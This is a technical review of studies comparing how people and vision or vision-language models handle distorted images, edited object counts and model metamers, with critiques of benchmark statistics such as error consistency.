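The model's accuracy on images with full-strength vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the distorted images evidently retain plenty of usable information. The gains also support the point about ImageNet-C, since they show how much training on a test's distortions can raise a model's score.

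Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relies on features that people do not use. The experiment cannot settle this, because people did not get comparable practice. Participants warmed up on other distortions so that they would not learn the ones in the test. With thousands of examples and feedback, they might also learn to recognize what is in a picture made of vertical strokes.

At the higher strengths, these distortions are no longer meaning-preserving, because most people stop giving the right answer. A model that still outputs "boat" has ignored a change that altered people's answers. This resembles excessive invariance, except that people can't tell what the picture shows, rather than deciding that it shows something else. This ability would be useful for a car's camera in heavy rain, but it is a mismatch if the model is meant to see as people do.

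### Errors on the same images

The text of *LAION-C* gives a range of 0 to 0.4 for the error consistency between people and models, while the caption of the corresponding plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues note that the range is about the same as in the 2021 benchmark. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and describe the models' strategies as "super-human".

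The conclusion is plausible, but error consistency is a poor guide to it here because models and people can differ in accuracy. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G is right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.06, even if EVA-G fails only on images that people also get wrong. On glitched images, where both are right about 71% of the time, their error consistency could be almost 1. Across all six distortions, the maximum for EVA-G and the average person is about 0.6.

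The range may also overstate agreement on individual images. Li and colleagues describe a single calculation for each model over the list of all human responses, which would mix the five distortion strengths. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of mildly distorted images and 15% of severely distorted ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. Their error consistency is zero within each group but 0.65 when the groups are combined, because both observers find severe distortion harder. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this by calculating error consistency at each strength before averaging. Similar ranges in the two benchmarks therefore don't show that the similarity between people and models has stayed the same.

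LAION-C also has no human noise ceiling. Every participant saw different images, so nobody can calculate how consistent people's errors are with one another. A score of 0.4 might therefore be far below human agreement or close to it.

A high score on LAION-C is evidence that a model names objects in these 16 categories about as accurately as people, or more accurately, under the listed distortions at the listed strengths. A high score on this or any similar benchmark doesn't show that the model perceives distorted images as people do, which would require separate evidence about which images it gets wrong and what it mistakes them for.

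Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, compared 27 people with 24 models on photographs covered by circular masks that left between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. As with LAION-C's shapes and stickers, several models beat people on the covered images, especially models trained on images paired with text. These models also made the most human-like mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears or trucks with cars. Models trained on images alone often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, perhaps because those objects have round parts that look like the masks.

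Even so, no model resembled people as closely as people resembled one another in which categories were hard. In which categories were confused with each other, the two best models reached only about half the similarity found between people. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, which may explain why models were more accurate. The short viewing time is less likely to explain the gap in confusions, because it was the same for all the people being compared with one another.

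### Distortions ranked by how hard people find them

Different distortions are measured in different units, such as pixels for the width of a blur filter and per cent for contrast, and neither unit indicates how hard an image has become to recognise. An average over all strengths therefore mixes images that almost everyone recognises with images that nobody does. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) rescaled 65 conditions from the model-vs-human benchmark by how much each one lowers people's accuracy. A condition is one distortion at one strength, usually with responses from four people.

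They first convert each person's accuracy *a* into a logit,

l = ln[a / (1 − a)],

which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Each condition then gets a score called Glass's delta:

Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

For undistorted images, the mean logit is 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation is 0.28. If everyone in a condition were equally accurate, the scores would be as follows.

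| People's accuracy (%) | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 80 | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 50 | 0 | −7.6 |
| 20 | −1.39 | −12.6 |
| 6.25 (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Δ puts the conditions in the same order as the mean logit alone, because the undistorted mean and standard deviation are the same for every condition. The method's contribution is to measure distortions by their effect on people. By this measure, a certain strength of blur, a filter that leaves only fine detail and a local scrambling of the image are about equally hard, though they look very different.

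A statistical model that fits several bell curves to the scores divided the conditions into four groups. In the *reference* group, distortion makes little or no difference to people's accuracy. Accuracy drops moderately in the *near* group and much further in the *far* group. In the *extreme* group, people do no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues leave the extreme group out of their comparison because there is little point in comparing a model's errors with random guesses. The far group has the least clear boundaries because the benchmark has few conditions in that range.

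The grouping also reflects how people make mistakes, since the categories they confuse depend more on how hard the images are than on the kind of distortion. Two equally difficult conditions often produce similar confusions, even if one uses noise and the other blur.

### Which models fail as people do

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people on the near and far groups. They used error consistency and a second measure, misclassification agreement, which covers only the images that both observers get wrong:

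misclassification agreement = (q_obs − q_exp) / (1 − q_exp).

Here q_obs is the share of those images that both observers give the same wrong label, and q_exp is the share expected by chance. If two observers both fail on 20 images and give the same wrong label to eight of them, where two matches would be expected by chance, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.33. Unlike error consistency, this measure depends on which wrong label each observer gives.

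At very low contrast, people agree strongly about which images they can't recognise, but hardly at all about what those images seem to show. But with moderate uniform noise, they tend to give the same wrong answer.

To rank the models, the team averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people, so a score of 1 would mean that a model is as similar to people as they are to one another. VLMs and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers in the near group, while VLMs and vision transformers were more human-like than convolutional networks in the far group. (The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its results and abstract agree on the order given here.) VLMs were therefore the most consistently human-like family, although no model came close to the agreement between people.

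These VLMs are versions of CLIP and BLIP that match images to text, so the finding may not extend to models that answer in words. The cause is also uncertain, because the VLMs had trained on far more images than most of the other models. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier investigated why CLIP's errors were unusually human-like. More data alone did not explain it, since Noisy Student had nearly as much and scored poorly. Neither retraining a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP nor applying CLIP's training method to a ResNet-50 helped. The advantage appeared only when they combined that method with a vision transformer.

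Differences in accuracy may account for part of the change in ranking. Models can still differ in accuracy when conditions are grouped by how difficult they are for people. If people are right 75% of the time and a vision transformer 95%, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.27. If people are right 50% of the time and a convolutional network 10%, the limit is 0.2. Vision transformers often did better than people on mild distortions, and the accuracy of convolutional networks fell sharply on some severe ones, so each family would drop in the ranking roughly where Xu and colleagues found it did.

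This problem affects misclassification agreement less, because that measure counts only the images that both observers get wrong. Convolutional networks scored very low on it for all the severe distortions, which suggests that their mistakes there are unlike people's. For mild distortions, several models came close to the human level. Models therefore differ from people less in what they mistake an object for than in which images they get wrong, at least when the images are still fairly easy.

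### Contrast and colourfulness

People and models might fail on different distorted images because they differ in something more basic, such as how faint a pattern they can detect. Psychologists test this in people by measuring the lowest contrast at which they can see patterns of different fineness, given in cycles per degree of the visual field. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast, so a pattern that becomes visible at 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50. Human sensitivity is highest at about four to six cycles per degree and declines for finer patterns.

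Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, measured the same curve for four small VLMs. They showed each model filtered noise at various contrasts and asked whether it could see a pattern, using 25 wordings of the question. A model's threshold was the contrast at which it said "yes" half the time. Averaged over all the wordings, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's curve had the most human-like shape, with a correlation of 0.85, but its sensitivity was much lower than people's. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to people's sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.70. No model matched people in both shape and sensitivity.

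Single wordings match the human curve much less well. When the team correlated each wording's curve with the human curve and averaged the correlations, both of these models scored −0.24. The human-like shape appears in the average over many wordings but not in the curve for a typical wording.

The method may be partly to blame. A threshold based on "yes" answers depends on how readily the model answers "yes", which could easily change with a small change in wording, such as "texture" instead of "pattern". Asking which of two images contains the pattern would largely avoid this problem. The horizontal position of a model's curve is also somewhat arbitrary, because a model has no viewing distance. The team treated each image as four degrees wide, and a different choice would move the curve's peak.

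*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models, and did ask for choices between two images. The images came from seven methods for fitting scenes with a very wide range of brightness onto an ordinary screen, each applied to ten scenes. From each pair, twenty people and six VLMs chose the image with more contrast, the more colourful one, and the better one overall. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ordering of the seven methods and people's.

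| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Grok-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 0.14 | 0.89 |

For overall quality, GPT-5.2 reached 0.86 and the other five models between 0.54 and 0.64. No model was close to people on all three questions. Many of these differences could be chance, since there were only seven methods to rank. But InternVL orders colourfulness almost as people do and contrast almost at random, so it probably doesn't share a general human sense of how an image looks.

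A model that answers consistently does not necessarily agree with people. Mehmood and colleagues asked every question three times. Claude's contrast judgements varied in only 1.9% of cases, the lowest figure of the six, but its ordering matched people's only moderately. The models generally agreed better with people when the differences between the images were larger. They may therefore notice an obvious loss of contrast as people do, but differ from people on the mildest changes in a distortion benchmark.

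### Markers and compression

Some details that people would hardly notice can also change a model's score. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, studied tests that mark points in a photograph and ask, for example, which of two points is closer to the camera. They kept the photographs and questions the same but drew the markers in 16 other styles, varying the colour, shape, size and label position. Among nine VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, changing the style moved accuracy by up to 21%. Marker size and label position usually mattered more than colour or shape, and no style was best for every model.

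The most striking example is InternVL3-8B on a depth test from BLINK, a popular benchmark. It ranks fourth of the nine models with the standard red circles, eighth with squares, and third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with larger labels. The fall to eighth is much more substantial than the rise to third. All the published scores are multiples of 1/85, which implies a test of 85 questions. InternVL3-8B rose to third because it got one more question right and Gemini got one fewer, whereas it fell to eighth after a net loss of 11 right answers.

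Feng and colleagues therefore built a larger test with about 2,200 questions. Most models' scores moved less on it, but some changes were still large. On questions about matching points in two pictures, smaller label text lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B by more than 10 percentage points each. The researchers did not test people, who would presumably give the same answers whether the dots were red or blue. A large marker, though, could hide the point it marks.

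JPEG compression had a similar effect. Saving the images at several quality settings of 70 and above, where people can barely see any difference, considerably changed the order of the models on BLINK's depth test. On MME, a benchmark of more general questions about images, only one pair of models swapped places. Answering a question about two exact points evidently depends more on fine detail than answering one about what a picture shows.

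Software that blurs or darkens a photograph often compresses it again when saving it. Some of a model's answers may therefore change because of the compression, or because they are so unstable that any small edit would change them. Experimenters can check by saving the undistorted photographs again at a slightly different quality and counting how many answers change. If mild blur changes hardly any more answers than that, there is little reason to conclude that the model is sensitive to blur in particular.

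## Edits that change how many parts an object has

Adding a fifth leg to an image of a dog changes the correct answer to "How many legs does it have?", whereas blur and noise only make the dog harder to see. A model that still answers "four" after the leg is added shows excessive invariance. This failure also occurs in classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs from the first half of 2025 on 91 altered animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. An image generator drew each animal and then added a leg, and the researchers kept only pictures that showed the extra leg clearly. When asked how many legs "this animal" had, the models were right 2.12% of the time on average, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet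 got none right.

The researchers also tested 78 people, who saw each picture for a fixed time and then chose from several answers.

| Observer | Right on altered animals (%) | Gave the usual count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 70.0 | 17.5 |
| People, 1 second | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| People, 2 seconds | 93.8 | 5.0 |
| Five VLMs | 2.1 | 94.1 |

When people see an image for only 0.2 seconds, they make the same kind of mistake as the models, and about 69% of their errors give the usual number of parts. They rarely make this mistake when they have two seconds, whereas the models made it with no such time limit.

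Leg counting is one of seven tests in the researchers' benchmark, VLMBias. The others use altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Across all seven, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar but wrong answer the researchers had predicted. The models answered every question correctly on a small set of unaltered pictures.

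Neither of two further tests quite supports Vo and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot tell altered pictures from originals. In the first, which asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models always answered "yes" to originals and correctly answered "no" to 25% of altered pictures. A model that saw no difference would have answered "no" equally often to both. The second test showed an animal beside its altered copy and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models answered "no" only 11.8% of the time, but the test included no pairs with equal numbers of legs, so a tendency to answer "yes" could explain much of this result.

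### How matched pairs separate poor counting from prior knowledge

A model may give a wrong count because it counts badly, or because it doesn't count and instead gives the number it learned in training. VLMBias does not fully separate these two causes, partly because some of its questions involve large numbers, such as the lines on a Go board. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 554 matched pairs of images. Each pair shows the same subject in the same setting, once with its usual number of some part and once with a different number. The altered images include a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a hand with seven fingers. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, and most of the counts are small.

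For each image, a model chose among four numbers, including the usual count and the edited one. Counting the parts and remembering the usual number lead to different answers only on edited images. The table compares people and 16 VLMs with two simple strategies.

| Who answers | Right on ordinary images (%) | Right on edited images (%) | Errors on edited images that give the usual count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
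| Always counts, but is wrong half the time | 50 | 50 | about 33 |
| Always gives the usual count | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of 16 VLMs | 91.6 | 49.5 | 77 |
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 | – |

The models' accuracy is 42 percentage points lower on edited images than on unedited ones, and most of their errors give the object's usual count. Poor counting alone would lower accuracy on both kinds of image and spread the errors over the three wrong options. On edited images, 39.1% of answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave one of the other two wrong numbers. If ordinary miscounts were equally likely to fall on each wrong option, they would account for about 5.7 points of the 39.1, and reliance on prior knowledge would explain the other 33 or so. The four options did not cause the effect, because accuracy was similar (46.8%) when models completed a sentence with a number of their own.

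It is harder to tell whether a model miscounted or never counted when the edit is very small. If a rabbit has three ears, a model that counts them but misses one answers two, and so does a model that assumes the usual number. A giraffe with five heads is a clearer case. The answer options are one, three, five and six, and a model that miscounts is more likely to choose three or six than one.

Accuracy on ordinary images is very weak evidence of which models actually count parts. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on edited ones, below two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Within most open families, larger models did better on edited images. But VLMBias found two open families in which the larger model gave the familiar wrong answer more often, so size alone doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles edited images.

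Counting ability still matters. Accuracy on edited images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy also varied by subject. Models answered correctly for 82% of edited buildings but only 20% of edited insects and other crawling creatures, for which 73% of their answers gave the usual count.

The human scores need careful interpretation because Alzahrani and colleagues scored only the majority answer of the 25 people who judged each image. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right on about 98% of images. Individual accuracy is probably much higher than 70%, given that people reached 94% after two seconds in VLMBias. A more serious concern is that participants first had to pass a trial of ten images, six of them edited, including a cat with three legs and a dog with two tails. They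 therefore knew to expect unusual numbers of parts, but the models were given no such warning.

### Missing parts and extra parts

Models overlook missing parts much more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of answers when an edit removed parts, depending on how many, and in 22% to 36% when an edit added parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook, and that models then fill the gap from prior knowledge.

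Another possible reason is that ordinary photographs often hide parts of an object. A dog that shows three legs in a photograph nearly always has a fourth hidden behind the others, so "four" is usually the right answer to how many legs it has. There is no similar reason to answer "one" when a dog shows two tails. A model that has learned this from photographs would make more errors on removed parts than on added ones, even if it saw both kinds of edit equally well. Testing this would require separate scores for parts that something could hide, such as legs, and parts in plain view, such as the eyes of a face seen from the front.

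The asymmetry fits the earlier finding that models kept applying a new name to objects with missing parts after people had stopped. It does not explain the VLMBias results on animal legs, where every edit added a leg and models still gave the usual count 94% of the time. The models in that test were older, and an extra leg on a four-legged animal is probably harder to spot than an extra head or tail.

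### Attempts to make models count

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five ways to reduce the bias toward the usual count. The table shows the average change on edited images, in percentage points.

| What the researchers changed | Models tested | Right answers | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject's name with a general word | 16 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Blurred everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
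| Warned that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Turned on reasoning mode | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthened attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

People are 48 points ahead of the models on these images, so each method closes less than a tenth of the gap. The researchers do not report combining them.

Asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot" made almost no difference, so the word "parrot" does not trigger the usual answer. Recognising the parrot in the picture is apparently enough. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to the question lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.75 points on average, but the drop came mostly from chess positions and flags. The name changed nothing for animals, where the picture makes the subject obvious and accuracy was already close to zero, so the two results are compatible.

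Models count better when the subject is blurred except for the relevant parts, as we would expect if they recognise the subject and then recall its usual count. However, the blur also shows which parts matter, which could help by itself, and some subjects can still be recognised from the sharp parts alone, as a bird can from its feet. Removing or changing the background in VLMBias had a much larger effect. Right answers rose by 21 points and the familiar wrong answers fell by 41, so other wrong answers rose by about 20. Those models had trouble counting even when they no longer relied on the familiar answer.

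**Warnings.** Warning models that counts might be unrealistic and telling them to count only what they saw raised their accuracy to 53.8%, while people's accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.8%. Vo and colleagues raised models' accuracy by two to three points by telling them either to check their answers or not to assume anything from prior knowledge.

A more specific hint had a much larger effect. When GPT-4.1 was shown one normal and one five-legged animal, then told that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. This is not strong evidence that the model could already count the legs, because every altered animal in the test had exactly one extra leg, and a model could get the right answer by adding one to the usual number. The same hint cut how often o4-mini gave the usual count from 97% of cases to 13%, but the model still could not count the legs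 and was right just 8.3% of the time.

Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem in text before it answers. The 3.8-point gain from this mode in *CounterCount* comes from a single run of four open models, two small and two larger. In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, perhaps because models reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer harm. It used pictures of rare but real situations, such as a boy who has written the wrong answer to a sum. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51% to 43%. This result may differ from the one in *CounterCount* because Qwen3-VL-8B was following an instruction in the prompt, while the four models in *CounterCount* used a reasoning mode built in by their developers.

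**Attention.** As a model forms its answer, attention determines how much each patch of the image contributes. In each of the model's many attention heads, patch *j* has a score z_j and receives the weight

w_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Adding log α to the attention scores of the patches that contain the counted parts multiplies their attention weight by α relative to the other patches. If those patches had 5% of the attention in one head, setting α to 3 would raise their share to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. Alzahrani and colleagues applied this to the 5% to 10% of heads that already focused most on the marked region. In some versions, they also blocked those heads from using the rest of the image.

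All 14 open models improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. But the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model using the same images on which they measured the improvement, which would produce some gain even if the method did nothing. They describe the result as an upper bound. The method also needs someone to mark the relevant parts by hand, so it helps explain the errors but is not a practical remedy.

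### Failing to encode a change and failing to use it

A model that answers that a five-legged dog has four legs may have failed to encode the extra leg or failed to use what it encoded. The first failure calls for a better encoder or a closer view of the image, while the second calls for changing how the language model uses its input.

Vo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM. They trained a probe on thousands of pictures to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. They ran the same test on pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

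| Where the answer comes from | Animals (% right) | Rectangles (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the connecting layer | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could still distinguish them from four-legged animals at the last layer before the answer. Most of the information therefore remains in the language model but does not affect its answer. This agrees with the earlier probe study of colour, material and shape.

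However, the probe may have been detecting traces of editing rather than legs. The five-legged animals had been through an extra round of editing, and the four-legged ones presumably had not. Image editors can leave faint traces across a picture, and a probe trained on thousands of examples could learn to find them. The probe was still 96% accurate when the pictures were cropped to the legs, but the crop also contained the edited area. A fairer control would use four-legged animals altered with the same editor, for instance by recolouring one leg. The model's score of 65.5% on rectangles also shows that it counts poorly even when there is no usual answer.

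*CounterCount* reports that, on edited images, the counted parts received 35% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B. This is a correlation, and large, conspicuous parts could both attract more attention and be easier to count. Removals could also contribute to the difference, since models do worst on them and a missing tail leaves little to attend to. The experiment that strengthened attention is better evidence because it changed attention directly, but the gain was small.

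A model can also attend to the right place and still miscount. Vo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image of an Audi badge with five rings instead of four. In its final layer, the model attended strongly to all five rings, but it answered "four".

The most striking improvement came from models trained to point, meaning that they output the coordinates of each thing they count. Molmo-72B was right about 90% of altered animals when it pointed and 49% overall. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, reached 74%. The Molmo models chose when to point, so they may have done so on easier pictures, but Moondream always pointed. Telling the five general VLMs to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by only 0.7 points. Even a small model can apparently find an extra leg in these pictures if it has been trained to locate every leg before giving a number.

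Failure to use available information is therefore a good explanation for many of these errors, at least in small open models whose internals researchers can examine. The evidence for commercial models is indirect, and some of their errors may come from the encoder, especially when the altered part is tiny. In VLMBias, models answered correctly for 17.6% of altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of altered car badges, which take up much less of the picture.

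### Newer models

*CounterCount* tested its models with reasoning off unless stated otherwise, but many people now use models that reason by default. It also limited answers to 128 tokens (short pieces of text). The two commercial models it tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, date from mid-2026 and are no longer the newest. All its images are synthetic, because a real photograph of a six-wheeled car rarely has a matching photograph of the same car with four wheels.

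Results on earlier models suggest slow and uneven progress. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on the altered chess positions in VLMBias, about twice the score of the best of the original five models, but only 4.8% on animal legs. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which uses other edited images, GPT-5 was right on 93.2% of the original counting pictures and 15.1% of the edited ones. Nearly all its wrong answers on the edited pictures matched the count expected from prior knowledge. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on two parts of VLMBias. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on logos and 36% on game boards, compared with 12% and zero for GPT-4.1.

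Prior knowledge can also override the image in tasks other than counting. Ma and colleagues first asked each model their questions without a picture, to find out what it expected, and then added a picture that showed something else. GPT-5.5 kept its original answer in 26% of these conflicts, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. Unlike comparing answers with a fixed "usual count", this method doesn't assume that every model has the same expectations.

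*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from late 2026, on visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions in at least one of three attempts, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers removed questions that models found easy, so these figures do not show how often GPT-6 Astra miscounts in general. They also do not measure how often a model gives the usual number of parts instead of counting them. For example, one question asks for the number of rings of a certain colour, and the answer is 106.

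One of the benchmark's reading questions is more like the five-legged dog example. A speech bubble in a comic contains the meaningless letters "cirto", where a reader might expect "grito", Spanish for "shout". GPT-6 Astra answered "Grito" all three times. At least some errors of this kind persist in a much newer model, though a single example cannot show how common they are.

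## Images that a model represents alike and people cannot recognise

An experimenter who adds a fifth leg to a picture of a dog is testing a change they already suspect models might overlook. Models may also ignore changes that nobody would think to test, and model metamers can expose these. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity inside a model as a given photograph. A computer searches for any such image, and people then report what they see in it.

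The term "metamers" comes from research on colour, where it describes lights that differ physically but look the same. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both lights affect them equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

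### How to make a metamer

A network processes an image in stages, each of which turns the previous stage's numbers into new ones. The researchers first record all the numbers, A, that a photograph produces at one stage. They then take an image of random noise, which produces different numbers, A′, and adjust its pixels in small steps to reduce

error = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in A. If the photograph gives (3, 4) and the new image gives (3, 3.5), the error is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The network itself stays fixed throughout. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps for each image.

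In a feedforward network, information only moves from earlier stages to later ones, so if two images produce the same activity at one stage, they also produce the same activity at every later stage. For example, if a stage adds two numbers, the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 4) both give 7, and later stages receive only the 7. The images' activity at earlier stages can still differ. Some networks have connections that skip stages, so the team matched activity only at points where all the paths join.

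An image can usually be changed in many ways without affecting the output of a network's late stages. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while the final stage of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. To a first approximation, any photograph can therefore be changed slightly in at least 149,528 independent ways without changing that output. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) make the same general point about vision encoders in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. Human vision must discard a lot of information too, so ignoring some changes is not a fault in itself, but it becomes one if those changes turn a dog into something people cannot recognise.

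The search never produces an exact match, and an image could be unrecognisable because the search failed. Feather and colleagues therefore kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. The network's activity for the metamer had to resemble its activity for the photograph more closely than chance would explain on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to put both images in the same category, out of 16.

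### What people saw

The team made metamers of 400 photographs for ten visual networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. Twenty-two people saw images from the first five networks, and another 21 saw images from the rest. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and participants clicked on one of 16 icons. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.

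Metamers from early stages closely resemble the photograph, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and for the last stages their accuracy was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Many late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so the images apparently did not resemble another object either. The networks still recognised these late metamers about as well as the photographs, which is an extreme form of excessive invariance.

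The correlations between the activity for a metamer and for its photograph were generally close to 1, and metamers with slightly worse matches were not harder to recognise, so poor matching does not explain the result. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on the repainted photographs that strengthen shape bias, which means a preference for texture is not the cause. Two speech-recognition networks had the same problem, and metamers made from their late layers sounded like noise.

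### Why passing the test proves less than failing it

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in the metamer rather than judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. Naming is the fairer test because people can see that two photographs show a dog from different angles, but training a network only to name objects doesn't require it to represent that difference.

If a network ignored only changes that people also ignore when naming objects, people would put every one of its metamers in the right category. Unrecognisable metamers therefore show that the network ignores other changes too. Recognisable metamers are not enough to show that a network shares people's invariances. A network that copied its input would ignore nothing, so its only metamer would be the original photograph. People would recognise it even though the network could not recognise anything.

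### Which networks do better

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same despite small changes to an image that are chosen to alter that answer. This training made metamers much more recognisable to people, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less well than photographs.

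However, resistance to perturbations does not seem to make the metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, the two had a correlation of 0.73, but mainly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet show more clearly that resisting adversarial perturbations and having recognisable metamers are separate properties. One smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain. They resisted perturbations equally well, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mostly at its middle stages, with little improvement at the final ones. This is possible because adversarial perturbations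 test for changes that only the model reacts to, while metamers test for changes that only people react to.

Networks with similar brain-prediction scores can still have very different metamers. These scores measure how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from the brain's visual areas. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a leading brain-prediction benchmark at the time, yet people could not recognise their late metamers. Across the 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between brain scores and how recognisable the metamers were in any of four brain areas. The networks' brain scores were all fairly similar, which makes a correlation harder to detect but also means the scores barely distinguish networks whose metamers differ a lot. Accuracy on distorted and other out-of-distribution images did not predict recognisable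 metamers either.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, just as people had. Across 219 network stages, how well other networks recognised a stage's metamers strongly predicted how well people did.

A likely reason is that the search can change anything the network ignores. If the network ignores only what is irrelevant to recognising a dog, the metamer keeps the cues that other observers need. If it also ignores useful cues because of accidents of its design or training, the search scrambles them, and neither people nor other networks can use them. Feather and colleagues call a network's insensitivity to such cues an idiosyncratic invariance. On this account, late metamers are recognisable only to the network they came from.

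The correlation partly reflects early network stages, whose metamers look so much like the photograph that almost any observer recognises them. Adversarial training provides better evidence, because it made metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks. This suggests that it removed some invariances specific to individual networks.

If so, matching several networks at once should remove them too. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusted each image to match one network for a few steps, then the next, in rotation. On average, about 25 other networks recognised 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Sets of convolutional networks produced recognisable late metamers, but sets of vision transformers did not. The improvement fits the idea of idiosyncratic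 invariances, but matching four networks also constrains many more numbers than matching one, and that alone could keep the image closer to the photograph.

Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers from convolutional networks as more human-like, but they tested no people. Other networks are an imperfect substitute for people, because they recognised only 48% of early-stage metamers and, as the researchers note, misclassified some images that remained clear to people.

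People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Nobody can test this directly, because the search needs full access to the observer's internal activity. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They made 1,008 images that each led two adversarially trained classifiers to favour different labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because each choice a person made matched exactly one of the two classifiers. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

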